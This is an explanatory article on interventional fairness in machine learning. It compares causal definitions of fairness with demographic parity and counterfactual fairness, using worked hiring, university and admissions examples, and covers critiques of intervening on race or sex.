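# Interventional fairness in machine learning: measuring unfairness by intervening on a sensitive attribute

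## Causal graphs, interventions and the sensitive attribute

Interventional fairness is a way of checking whether a machine learning model's predictions depend on a personal characteristic such as sex, race or disability. The model, or predictor, uses facts about a person to predict an outcome, such as whether an applicant will do well in a job or a borrower will default. An analyst writes down a causal model of how those facts come about, sets the characteristic to one value for everybody in the causal model, then to another, and compares the resulting predictions. Roughly, the predictor is fair in this sense if the two distributions of predictions match, and the distance between them measures how unfair it is.

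The characteristic in question is called the sensitive attribute, written A. Y is the true outcome, and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the prediction of it. For example, Ŷ might be a bank's forecast of whether a customer will default, and Y whether the customer does. The fairness question here is about Ŷ, because the bank controls its forecast.

An older and simpler check needs no causal model. Demographic parity requires equal distributions of predictions among people observed to have different values of A. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write it as

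P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1),

where the vertical bar means "among people who have". Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out an awkward consequence: if the true outcome differs between the groups, a predictor that was right every time would break the rule. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, raise a different problem. A and the prediction can go together statistically even when A has no influence on the prediction at all, and demographic parity treats that case just like one where A does the damage. Separating the two takes some account of what causes what.

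### Graphs, equations and noise

A causal graph is the usual way to write down how variables affect one another. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it started. A node's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its descendants are the variables it affects, directly or through others.

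*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses the example of hiring for physically demanding jobs. A simplified version has four nodes: gender (A), education (E), the score on a strength test (S) and the prediction (Ŷ). Gender and education each have an arrow to the strength score, and all three have an arrow to the prediction. So S and Ŷ are descendants of A, and E is not.

The strongest assumption in this graph is that gender does not influence education, which is why there is no arrow between them. A missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be zero. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, therefore locate a graph's assumptions in its missing arrows. Anyone who thinks that gender influences education would need a different graph.

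A structural causal model adds an equation for every variable, giving its value from its parents and a noise term. For the strength test the equation is

S = f(A, E, U_S),

where U_S, the noise, covers everything else that moves the score, such as how the applicant slept. The standard set-up takes the noise terms to be independent of one another. If some outside factor feeds two variables at once, it is a common cause, and the analyst has to draw it as a node. The equals sign works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program: gender and education help to fix the score, but altering the score would leave gender where it was. To generate one imaginary applicant, draw the noise terms at random and work through the equations from the top of the graph downwards. Doing this many times gives a population.

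The predictor is also a node in the graph, with an arrow from every feature and no arrows out. Its equation is Ŷ = h(A, E, S), with its own noise term if the predictor is partly random. As Chikahara notes, h is a known function because it is the trained model, which the employer can run on any input. All the causal uncertainty is in how the features arise. For example, nobody knows the true form of f for strength scores.

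### Replacing an equation with a constant

An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces A's equation with the constant a. The other equations stay the same, so the effects of the change carry through the model. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into A and keeps the arrows out of it. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, gives a machine-checked proof that replacing the equation removes exactly the same dependencies as deleting the arrows. The graph is the same for do(A = 0) and do(A = 1), because the values appear only in the equations. The distribution of predictions under an intervention, P(Ŷ | do(A = a)), is the interventional distribution. An interventional gap is any numerical distance between the interventional distributions for two values of A.

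*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 1994) uses a barometer to illustrate the difference between observing a variable and setting it. An observed low reading is evidence of a coming storm, but a low reading produced by tampering with the instrument is not. Tampering is uninformative because changing a variable can affect only its descendants, and the weather is not a descendant of the barometer. Ordinary conditional probability has one expression for both cases, so the do notation adds a separate one for setting a variable.

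The idea is much older than the study of fair algorithms. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) credits Strotz and Wold (1960) with first explicitly treating an intervention as "wiping out" equations from a model. Fairness researchers took up the idea in earnest in 2017. That year, Kusner and colleagues described theirs as the first explicitly causal approach to fairness, although Kilbertus and colleagues cited earlier work that had used causal reasoning to find discrimination in existing data sets. In *Capuchin*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) then defined fairness using interventions alone. Chikahara starts from their work, as do Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*.

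It is tempting to think that do(A = a) amounts to editing the gender field on the application form and running the predictor again. It doesn't, and some invented numbers for the hiring graph show why. Let A = 1 for women and E = 1 for applicants with vocational training, and suppose that

S = 60 − 8A + 5E + U_S

Ŷ = 0.5S + 3E,

so that Ŷ is a suitability score and the predictor ignores gender. Editing the gender field changes no prediction. Under do(A = 0), however, substituting the first equation into the second gives Ŷ = 30 + 5.5E + 0.5U_S, and under do(A = 1) it gives Ŷ = 26 + 5.5E + 0.5U_S. The whole distribution drops by four points, because the intervention also changes the strength scores. Now add 4A to the predictor's formula. The new predictor uses gender quite openly, and its interventional gap is zero, since the bonus cancels the loss that comes through the strength test. Whether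 that loss was unfair to begin with, in a job that needs strength, depends on whether strength counts as an admissible attribute, meaning a feature through which A may legitimately influence the prediction.

### A worked example: disability and age

Suppose a university uses a predictor to forecast which students will pass a course. The sensitive attribute is registered disability, with A = 1 for students who have one. A second variable is age, with Z = 1 for students over 50. Age affects both A and the prediction, Ŷ. Older students are more likely to have a registered disability, and the predictor gives them a lower chance of passing whether or not they have one. The graph has three arrows, from Z to A, from Z to Ŷ and from A to Ŷ.

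Half the students are over 50. Of these, 40% have a registered disability, against 10% of the rest. If each noise term is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the complete model is:

Z = 1 if U_Z < 0.5, and otherwise 0

A = 1 if U_A < 0.1 + 0.3Z, and otherwise 0

Ŷ = 1 (a predicted pass) if U_Ŷ < 0.8 − 0.1A − 0.2Z, and otherwise 0

Here U_Ŷ stands for the rest of the student's record, which the example takes to be unrelated to age and disability. In a class of 1,000 students, the model produces these numbers on average:

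| Age | Registered disability | Students | Predicted pass rate | Predicted passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or under | No | 450 | 0.8 | 360 |
| 50 or under | Yes | 50 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Over 50 | No | 300 | 0.6 | 180 |
| Over 50 | Yes | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |

Without any intervention, the predictor passes 540 of the 750 students without a disability, a rate of 0.72, and 135 of the 250 with one, a rate of 0.54. The predictor therefore falls short of demographic parity by 0.18.

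The intervention do(A = 0) replaces the second equation with A = 0 for every student. Nobody's age changes, because age is not a descendant of disability, so the class still has 500 students on each side of 50. The pass rate is 0.8 for the younger half and 0.6 for the older half, so the predictor passes 700 students, an overall rate of 0.70. Under do(A = 1), the pass rates for the two halves are 0.7 and 0.5, and the overall rate is 0.60. The interventional gap is therefore 0.10.

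The other 0.08 comes from age. Among students with a disability, 80% are over 50; among those without, 40% are. The predictor takes 0.2 off the pass rate of older students regardless of disability, and a difference of 40 percentage points in the share of older students, times 0.2, is 0.08. Comparing the two groups as observed charges all of this to disability. The intervention gives both sides of the comparison the same mix of ages, so it drops out. (The sum is easy here because every equation is known. With real data the analyst has to recover the same quantity by adjusting or reweighting the records.)

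Suppose the university removes disability from the predictor, so that the pass rate is 0.8 for younger students and 0.6 for older ones. The observed rates become 0.72 for students without a disability and 0.64 for students with one. The observed gap is still 0.08, but the interventional gap is zero, which is the situation Kilbertus and colleagues had in mind. The observed gap can also understate the interventional gap. Suppose the original predictor had instead favoured older students by 0.2, with pass rates for younger and older students of 0.6 and 0.8 without a disability and 0.5 and 0.7 with one. The observed rates would then be 0.68 and 0.66. An auditor checking demographic parity would find a gap of 0.02 and might well approve the predictor, although registering a disability still lowers a student's pass rate by 0.10.

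In *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) prove that, in general, the observed gap equals the causal effect plus the difference between the two groups' "spurious effects". A group's spurious effect is its observed rate minus its rate under intervention. In the university example, this is 0.72 − 0.70 = 0.02 for students without a disability and 0.54 − 0.60 = −0.06 for students with one, a difference of 0.08. Most of this difference comes from students with a disability because their ages are further from those of the whole class.

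Plecko and Bareinboim also measured a spurious effect in real data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict reoffending. The rate of predicted reoffending among White defendants was 2.6 percentage points lower than the rate they estimated for the whole population with race set to White. Age accounted for 2.2 of those points and sex for the rest. These estimates depend on their causal graph, in which age and sex are associated with race but not affected by it.

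Setting a variable that has no parents has the same effect as observing it, as Salimi and colleagues note, because there are no incoming arrows to delete. Age has no parents in the university example, so suppose the university asks about age discrimination instead. The predicted pass rate is 0.79 for students of 50 or under and 0.56 for older students, and intervening on age gives the same figures. The predictor's direct use of age accounts for 0.20 of the 0.23 gap. The other 0.03 comes through disability, which is 30 percentage points more common among older students and lowers the predicted pass rate of disabled students by 0.1.

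When age is the sensitive attribute, disability is a mediator, meaning that it carries part of age's effect, and intervening on age includes that part. When disability is the attribute, age is a confounder, a source of association that intervening on disability removes. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) propose a template called the Standard Fairness Model, in which the analyst only has to sort variables into these two roles, not work out every arrow among them. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses the same template.

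This sorting greatly affects how one reads a gap. Plečko and Bareinboim model admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. In their model, gender has no parents and does not directly affect the admissions decision. Men choose a science department with probability 0.7 and women with probability 0.5, and applying to one raises the chance of admission by 0.7. Multiplying the 0.2 difference in department choice by 0.7 gives the full gap of 0.14. Because department choice is a mediator, the entire gap remains under an intervention on gender.

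## When a predictor counts as interventionally fair

Researchers use the name "interventional fairness" for at least three definitions. A predictor can meet one and fail another, so whether the gap in the Berkeley model counts as unfair depends on the definition. The simplest counts all of gender's influence, including influence through department choice. The other two also fix some of the remaining variables by intervention, for example to compare men and women in the same department.

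### Three definitions with one name

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, give the simplest definition, which may be called the basic condition. A predictor is fair if

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′))

for every prediction y and every pair of values a and a′.

They credit this to Kilbertus and colleagues, but the definition in that paper is different. Kilbertus and colleagues separate an attribute such as race from its proxies, which are observable things that the attribute affects, such as a person's name. Their rule against "proxy discrimination" compares interventions on a proxy P and leaves A alone. In their linear example, A affects both P and a feature X, and P also affects X:

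X = αA + βP + U_X.

The predictor Ŷ = X − βP passes their test because the subtraction removes the proxy's contribution to X. But substituting the equation for X gives Ŷ = αA + U_X, so if α is not zero, changing A still shifts every prediction and the basic condition fails.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Kilbertus and colleagues come closer to the basic condition. They require the distribution of predictions to stay the same under interventions on A while a further intervention holds certain variables fixed. If no variables are held fixed, this is the basic condition. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) defines a nearly identical condition, "population fairness", which requires predictions under do(A = a) to have the same distribution as predictions without any intervention. The paper assumes that A has no causes in the model, which makes the two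 conditions equivalent. Without that assumption, population fairness is stricter.

Salimi and colleagues ask for much more. Take any set K of variables other than A and Ŷ. A predictor is K-fair if, for every combination of values k,

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = 0), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = 1), do(K = k)).

A predictor counts as interventionally fair only if it is K-fair for every possible set K. This condition is stricter than the basic one, which covers only the empty set. With ten other variables, there are 1,024 sets to check.

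The paper shows why the other sets matter with the example of a college that has two departments. Department 1 admits only qualified men and Department 2 admits only qualified women. Half the applicants are qualified and half apply to each department, regardless of gender. If an intervention makes every applicant male, the college admits those who are qualified and applied to Department 1, which is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the total. Making every applicant female also gives 1/4. (The paper prints 1/2, but its own numbers give 1/4.) The basic condition therefore holds exactly, even though each department rejects every applicant of one gender. If the intervention also sends everyone to Department 1, the college admits half of the applicants when all are made male and none when all are made female. Sending everyone to Department 2 reverses these figures. The college is therefore not K-fair when K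 contains the department, so it fails the strict condition.

Zuo and colleagues use a version in between, which may be called the fixed-set condition. The analyst chooses one set of admissible attributes, X_ad, and the equality has to hold whenever an intervention fixes them at some values x_ad:

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X_ad = x_ad)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(X_ad = x_ad)).

They cite Salimi and colleagues for this definition, but their version tests only one set, while the original tests many. Their phrase "for any given set" could mean all sets, but their measure of unfairness uses only one. Li and colleagues mention the same version in a footnote and suggest handling it by treating the admissible attributes as sensitive. This works for the calculation if the analyst only compares interventions with the same x_ad. Otherwise, the rule would also forbid strength from affecting who gets a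 job that requires it.

The earlier hiring example shows how much the three definitions differ. Being a woman (A = 1) lowers the strength score S by 8 points, and education E does not depend on gender. One predictor was 0.5S + 3E, and another added 4 points for women. If strength is admissible and we fix it at s, the first predictor becomes 0.5s + 3E, which no longer depends on gender, while the second becomes 0.5s + 3E + 4A, which still does. The table adds a predictor that uses education alone.

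| Predictor | Gap under the basic condition | Gap with strength fixed | Meets the strict condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5S + 3E | 4 points against women | None | No |
| 0.5S + 3E + 4A | None | 4 points in favour of women | No |
| 3E | None | None | Yes |

An auditor using the basic condition would approve the predictor with the bonus and reject the one without it, while an auditor using the fixed-set condition would do the reverse. Only the predictor that leaves out strength satisfies both conditions, and it is probably the worst of the three at finding people who can do the job.

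### Admissible attributes and justifiable fairness

Salimi and colleagues consider the strict condition too restrictive for practical use, so they let the user declare some attributes admissible. They call a predictor justifiably fair if it is K-fair for every K that includes all the admissible attributes. In the Berkeley case, they treat department choice as admissible. Every K must then include the department, so the comparison excludes the influence of gender through department choice. If no attributes are admissible, justifiable fairness is the same as the strict condition.

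The data cannot determine which attributes are admissible. Plečko and Meinshausen point out that physical strength might be a reasonable criterion for hiring someone to do a physical job, but not for recruiting students to an athletics training programme whose organisers do not want to give men an advantage. The causal graph could be the same in both cases.

Justifiable fairness is also stronger than the fixed-set condition. In the example of the college with two biased departments, suppose qualification is the admissible attribute. If an intervention makes everyone qualified, the college admits half of the men and half of the women. If it makes everyone unqualified, the college admits nobody. The fixed-set condition therefore holds. Justifiable fairness also requires checking larger sets, and it fails when qualification and department are both fixed, because Department 1 admits every qualified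 man and no qualified woman.

Checking every larger set would take too long in a big model, but the graph can make this unnecessary. Salimi and colleagues prove that a predictor is justifiably fair if every directed path from A to Ŷ passes through an admissible attribute. Fixing the admissible attributes then blocks every route by which A could affect the prediction, and fixing more variables cannot reopen one. Kilbertus and colleagues had already proposed the same test in 2017, calling the admissible attributes "resolving variables" and a path that avoids them all "unresolved discrimination". Zuo and colleagues use the same idea to give a practical rule that a predictor is fair if its only inputs are admissible attributes and variables that A does not affect.

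That rule can be expensive. In another linear example from Kilbertus and colleagues, an admissible attribute R affects a feature X, and A affects both:

X = αA + βR + U_X.

Leaving the sensitive attribute A out of a predictor's inputs makes interventional fairness harder to achieve. A predictor that uses only R and X can be fair only by giving X no weight, which also discards the legitimate influence of R on X. A predictor that also has A can use X − αA instead and keep the rest of the information in X.

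The converse of the theorem on paths requires an extra assumption called faithfulness. A distribution is faithful to a graph if its only independences are those that follow from the graph's structure, so no two influences cancel exactly. Under faithfulness, a predictor with a path that avoids the admissible attributes cannot be justifiably fair. Without this assumption, all of the distributions can be equal even when such a path exists.

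A common defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, is weak for predictors. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations arise naturally when people design predictors. Their own X − βP is an example, since they chose its coefficients to make two influences cancel. Training a model to shrink a gap is in effect a search for cancellations, so a gap of zero in such a model is poor evidence that A has no path to the prediction.

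An admissible attribute can also act as a proxy for A. Plečko and Meinshausen describe a case in which A affects a feature X and an admissible attribute R, and the true outcome Y depends on X but not on R. They remove A's influence from X before training, but the outcomes in the training data still differ between the groups, and R helps predict which group a person belongs to. A regression therefore gives R some weight and predicts higher outcomes for one group, even though R has no effect on the outcome. The gap disappears when R is fixed by intervention, so the predictor counts as interventionally fair. They propose limiting the average gap in predictions to the part of the gap in true outcomes that A produces through R. That part is zero here, so the predictor fails their test.

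### Fixing the department and comparing within departments

In the college with two biased departments, an analyst could compare men's and women's admission rates within each department instead of intervening on department, because nothing affects which department people choose. This does not work in general, as Salimi and colleagues show with two more invented colleges. The table gives the number of people each department admits out of those who apply, for 100 men and 100 women at each college. These counts follow from the admission rates in the paper.

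| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| College I, Department 1 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| College I, Department 2 | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| College I, total | 32 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| College II, Department 1 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| College II, Department 2 | 40 of 90 (44%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| College II, total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Both colleges satisfy demographic parity, and both satisfy the basic condition. Department is the only admissible attribute.

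In College I, the departments admit applicants based on their hobbies, which in this example match gender exactly. If everyone applied to Department 1, it would admit 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so College I is not justifiably fair. The totals don't show this because gender also affects where people apply, and most people of each sex apply to the department less likely to admit them.

College II is justifiably fair, even though each department admits women at a lower rate than men. Its departments admit every qualified applicant and nobody else, and half of each sex is qualified. The rates differ because department choice depends on qualification as well as gender. Only ten men apply to Department 1, and all of them are qualified, so they aren't comparable to the 50 women who apply there. If an intervention sent everyone to Department 1, it would admit half of the men and half of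 the women. Intervening on the department gives the right verdict on both colleges, while comparing rates within departments is right only about College I.

### Comparison with demographic parity

Demographic parity and the basic condition agree about these colleges because A has no parents in the graph and shares no hidden cause with the other variables. Whenever that holds, setting A is the same as observing it, so the two requirements are equivalent. Plečko and Meinshausen prove this for yes-or-no predictions. An analyst who draws sex as a variable with no causes and checks only the basic condition is therefore testing demographic parity. In such a model, the causal graph affects the result only when the analyst also fixes other variables.

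When something affects both A and the prediction, as age does in the university example, demographic parity can even hold exactly while A still has an effect. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, use a linear model in which this can happen. With the final variable read as a prediction, it is:

Z = U_Z

A = bZ + U_A

Ŷ = cA + dZ + U_Ŷ

The noise terms are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Under do(A = a), the average prediction is ca. Among people observed to have A = a, it is

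ca + dba / (1 + b²),

because a person's value of A is evidence about their Z. If b and d are both 1, the observed average rises by c + 1/2 for each unit of A, and the interventional average rises by c. With c = −1/2, demographic parity holds perfectly, and yet raising A by one unit lowers everybody's prediction by half a point.

Sensitive attributes in real data are often associated with variables that they do not affect. Plečko and Bareinboim tested two standard data sets and found that race is associated with both age and sex in COMPAS, while sex is associated with both age and race in Adult, which comes from US census records. All the p-values were below 0.001, and neither data set records anything that would explain the associations. It is therefore a substantial assumption in both cases that race or sex shares no hidden causes with the other variables.

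### Comparison with counterfactual fairness

The basic condition compares two distributions over the whole population. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed, is about people with particular features. Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction that a person would receive under do(A = a). The requirement is that

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for all values of x, y, a and a′. To work out the right-hand side, the analyst uses a person's actual features and attribute to infer what their noise terms could have been, changes A, and solves the equations again with the same noise.

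If this holds for every kind of person, it also holds on average across the population, so counterfactual fairness implies the basic condition. The reverse is not true. Salimi and colleagues give an example with a fair coin U and a prediction Ŷ = f(A, U), where

f(a, 0) = a and f(a, 1) = 1 − a.

Half the population gets a positive prediction under do(A = 0) and half under do(A = 1), so the basic condition holds, even though changing A reverses every person's prediction.

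The example also satisfies the formula for counterfactual fairness. It has no features that show how anyone's coin landed, so each person's chance of a positive prediction is 1/2 whichever value A takes. Salimi and colleagues report that the researchers who proposed the definition confirmed this. Plečko and Bareinboim attribute the result to an ambiguity in the original paper, which they think can be read in three ways. The first reading requires Ŷ(a) to equal Ŷ(a′) for each individual, with all of that person's noise terms held fixed. The second states the same condition in terms of probabilities, which changes nothing because no randomness remains once the noise is fixed. The coin example satisfies only the third reading, which is the formula above and averages over everyone with the same features and attribute.

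Whether a predictor meets the strict condition also depends on which variables the model contains. If the coin is one of them, the analyst can include it in K, and the predictor in the example then fails. Suppose instead that the coin is hidden but affects a test result, X = f(A, U), and that the predictor repeats this result, so that Ŷ = X. A person's test result and attribute together reveal the coin. Under the formula for counterfactual fairness, changing A therefore reverses everyone's prediction, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. It still meets the strict condition, because half the predictions are positive under either value of A when nothing else is fixed, and the prediction equals X regardless of A when X is fixed.

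A predictor can also be counterfactually fair but fail the strict condition, so neither condition implies the other. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, women at a startup perform their tasks one point better than men on average, and a biased executive adds one point to men's salaries. Each employee earns what they would have earned as the other sex, so the salaries are counterfactually fair on all three readings. If an intervention gives everyone the same performance, men earn one point more than women, and the strict condition fails.

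Counterfactual fairness also requires more knowledge. Plečko and Bareinboim alter the startup model by reversing the sign of the noise in men's performance. This noise is symmetrical around zero, so the graph, the observed data and the interventional distributions all stay the same. But changing a person's sex would now change their salary by twice the size of their performance noise, so counterfactual fairness fails. An analyst could not determine which model is correct from any amount of salary data. Loftus and colleagues accept that models with identical interventional distributions can differ in what they predict for the same person under two different values of A. They still think such models are naturally suited to studying fairness, because any non-trivial statement about fairness to individuals requires one.

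Researchers have also disagreed about whether counterfactual fairness is really different from demographic parity. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2023), Rosenblatt and Witter argued that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification can make any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that the claimed equivalence does not hold.

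The examples above favour Silva. Counterfactual fairness does imply demographic parity if A has no causes in the model and shares no hidden ones, because it implies the basic condition, which is then equivalent to demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues also expect analysts to treat the causes of a protected attribute as protected attributes themselves, which would bring many models under this rule. Where the rule does not apply, the implication can fail. The university's predictor that used age but not disability is counterfactually fair with respect to disability, yet its pass rates differ by 0.08. As for the other half of the claim, needing to modify a predictor suggests that it was not counterfactually fair to begin with. For example, the predictor that repeats the test result has perfect demographic parity, but it would reverse its prediction for everyone if A changed. The argument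 does still show that when A has no causes, a predictor that fails demographic parity cannot be counterfactually fair.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Plečko and Bareinboim relate many of these definitions to one another by taking the split of the observed gap into causal and spurious parts one step further. They call the causal part the total effect, and for a yes-or-no prediction it is the gap that the basic condition requires to be zero. It divides into a direct and an indirect effect. Let W stand for the mediators, and let Ŷ(1, W(0)) be the prediction under A = 1 when the mediators take the values that they would have had under A = 0. Then:

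Direct effect = P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1)

Indirect effect = P(Ŷ(1) = 1) − P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1)

The two add up to the total effect. (Plečko and Bareinboim define the indirect effect with the opposite sign and subtract it.)

In this analysis of College I, department is the only mediator, and hobbies count as part of the direct effect. The college admits 32% of men. If the men became women but still applied where men apply, 20% of them would face an admission rate of 20%, and the other 80% would face a rate of 80%. The college would admit 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them, so the direct effect is +36 percentage points. If they then applied where women apply, the rate would fall back to 32%, so the indirect effect is −36 points and the total effect is zero. Turning women into men gives exactly the same figures because each department favours a different sex, so the sign of the direct effect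 does not show that the college favours one sex overall.

Two models can also have the same total effect for different reasons. In Plečko and Bareinboim's Berkeley model, the gap of 0.14 is entirely indirect. In a second model they use for comparison, being male adds 0.14 to the chance of admission, and the choice of department has no effect on it. Both models have the same observed gap, and both fail the basic condition by 0.14. When the department is fixed by intervention, the gap is zero in the first model but still 0.14 in the second, which they describe as blatant direct discrimination. They conclude that training a model only to remove the total effect may introduce new discrimination, since one way to cancel an indirect effect is to add a direct one.

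A direct effect of zero is not enough either, because it is an average. Another startup in the same paper favours men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half the applicants are older, so the direct effect is zero. Among women alone it is 3.6 points, because slightly more than half of them are younger, and among younger applicants it is 20 points. The fixed-set condition is harder to satisfy through such cancellation. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that it implies a direct effect of zero when the admissible attributes are the mediators, but not the other way round. Age is not a mediator at this startup, so an analyst who fixed only the mediators would still miss the problem. The strict condition would reveal it because it requires fixing age as well.

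Plečko and Bareinboim therefore recommend measuring effects in the narrowest groups the data allow. Under the assumptions of their Standard Fairness Model, ordinary data are enough to work out direct and indirect effects for groups defined by the sensitive attribute or by confounders such as age. For groups defined by mediators, or for single individuals, an analyst generally needs further assumptions, even with a complete causal graph.

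None of the three versions of interventional fairness counts spurious effects, and Plečko and Bareinboim regard this kind of omission in counterfactual fairness as a serious limitation. Their example is redlining, in which a lender turns down applicants because of where they live. Suppose location is associated with race for historical reasons, but the analyst's graph has no arrow from race to location. If the lender's predictor uses only location, it meets all three conditions, whatever other variables the analyst fixes. It may still reject far more applicants from one racial group than from another.

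## What is changed when sex, race or disability is set by intervention

The lender in the redlining example meets all three conditions because the analyst's graph has no arrow from race to location. Whether that arrow belongs in the graph depends on what the node for race stands for. A person's race from birth can affect where they grow up and later live, but the race a loan officer perceives during a meeting cannot affect an address already on the form. An analyst would write do(A = a) for a change to either one, but the resulting gaps could be very different.

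### Three interventions on one hiring model

Suppose the employer in the earlier hiring example adds an interview. As before, A = 1 for women, E = 1 for applicants with vocational training, and the strength score is

S = 60 − 8A + 5E + U_S.

The interviewer perceives each applicant's gender, P, and gives women lower ratings:

R = 50 − 6P + U_R.

The interviewer then records the applicant's gender in a field on the form, F. Unless somebody intervenes, A, P and F are all equal. The predictor uses both scores, vocational training and the field:

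Ŷ = 0.5S + 0.5R + 3E − F.

| What the intervention changes | What else changes as a result | Gap against women |
|---|---|---|
| The gender field on the form (F) | Nothing | 1 point |
| The gender the interviewer perceives (P) | Rating, field | 3 + 1 = 4 points |
| The applicant's gender from birth (A) | Strength score, rating, field | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 points |

An engineer who wants to know whether the software itself uses gender needs the first figure. A researcher studying the total effect of being a woman on an applicant's chances needs the last. The middle figure is closest to what a discrimination lawsuit is about. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022) point out in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* that such a case usually concerns one employer's conduct, and that the employer may not be liable for everything that happened to the applicant earlier. For example,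 even if schools discriminated, an employer can lawfully select on educational achievements that the job requires.

### Flipping the input field

Software testers often measure the first of these gaps by changing the sensitive field in a row of data, leaving every other input alone, and checking whether the prediction changes. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. If the model predicts "no" for a person aged 23 and "yes" when the tester changes only the age to 33, Du and Chen count this as a fairness bug.

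This is the fixed-set condition with every other input treated as admissible. The predictor can be written as h(F, x), where F is the gender field and x stands for all the other inputs. Once an intervention fixes those inputs at x, gender can affect the prediction only through the field, so the condition becomes h(0, x) = h(1, x), which is what the tester checks. In the hiring example, both the strength score and the interviewer's biased rating count as legitimate under this test, so it detects 1 of the 8 points.

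If the employer deletes the gender field, the predictor passes automatically, even though women still lose 7 points through the two scores, which act as proxies for gender.

A big practical advantage of the test is that it needs no causal graph, because a tester can run the model on any input. If the model has no randomness, a changed prediction proves that it uses the field. Inputs that produce such a change are hard to find, so testers rely on programs that search for them. In the data sets that Du and Chen used, the number of possible rows ranged from about 9 million to 4 × 10¹⁵.

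CausalFT, a method for finding fairness bugs, comes closer to intervening on the sensitive attribute than flipping its field alone does. It estimates a causal graph from the training data, finds the feature with the strongest causal link to the sensitive attribute, and lets that feature also differ between the two rows being compared. Adding it to existing search programs improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons (93%) and revealed up to 420 more fairness bugs, though I would not count each extra bug as another case of discrimination.

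 If two rows differ in both age and marital status, marital status alone could account for the different predictions.

### The objection from social categories

Changing a field on a form is at least a clear instruction. Several critics argue that changing a person's race or sex is not.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, attacks detecting discrimination by comparing people who are identical except for race. Statisticians had long objected that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that there are ways round this practical problem but raises a deeper one. Racial categories came out of slavery, segregation and unequal access to housing and jobs, and a person's race has shaped so much of their life that nobody could swap it at the age of 23 and keep the rest. Imagining such a swap is like asking how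 a Clinton inauguration in January 2017 would have affected the number of people using Washington's Metro, because too much of the past would have to change as well.

Courts run into this problem when they ask for proof that race alone made the difference. Kohler-Hausmann, who wrote an expert report in one such case, describes 18 robbery stings in New York in which none of the 95 defendants was white. The judge refused to order the government to disclose more evidence, partly because the defendants could not point to a white person with a similar record who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers but had not been targeted. Unless a court takes a view on why such records differ by race, and on which differences it is fair to act on, it can insist on matching any number of features.

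In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) use this to object to causal graphs. An arrow from sex to department choice implies that the two are separate things, and that an analyst could break the link between them without altering anything else in the graph. Causal modellers call this assumption modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that it fails when one thing is part of what makes the other what it is.

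Their main illustration is Catholicism. A graph might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing that the Pope is infallible. An individual Catholic can stop going to Mass, but if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would be a different religion. A modular graph implies that everything else about it would stay the same. They think sex works similarly. The fact that more men than women apply to mathematics departments is part of what sex means in our society, rather than the effect of a separate trait.

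They also argue that sex discrimination matters because of these social facts. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and unkind, but this isn't the same sort of wrong as rejecting women, because earlobes have no social meaning. It would start to become the same sort of wrong if people with attached earlobes also grew up hearing that mathematics was not for them. A graph that separates sex from its "effects" therefore removes what made the direct effect of sex objectionable.

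This objection weakens some definitions of fairness more than others. The fixed-set condition concerns what would happen if sex changed and department choice did not, which makes little sense if department choice is part of sex. Under the basic condition, both can change. In the Berkeley model, the gap under the basic condition is 14 percentage points whether department choice is an effect of sex or a part of it. The analyst still has to decide which features change along with the category and which stay fixed, as age did in the university example.

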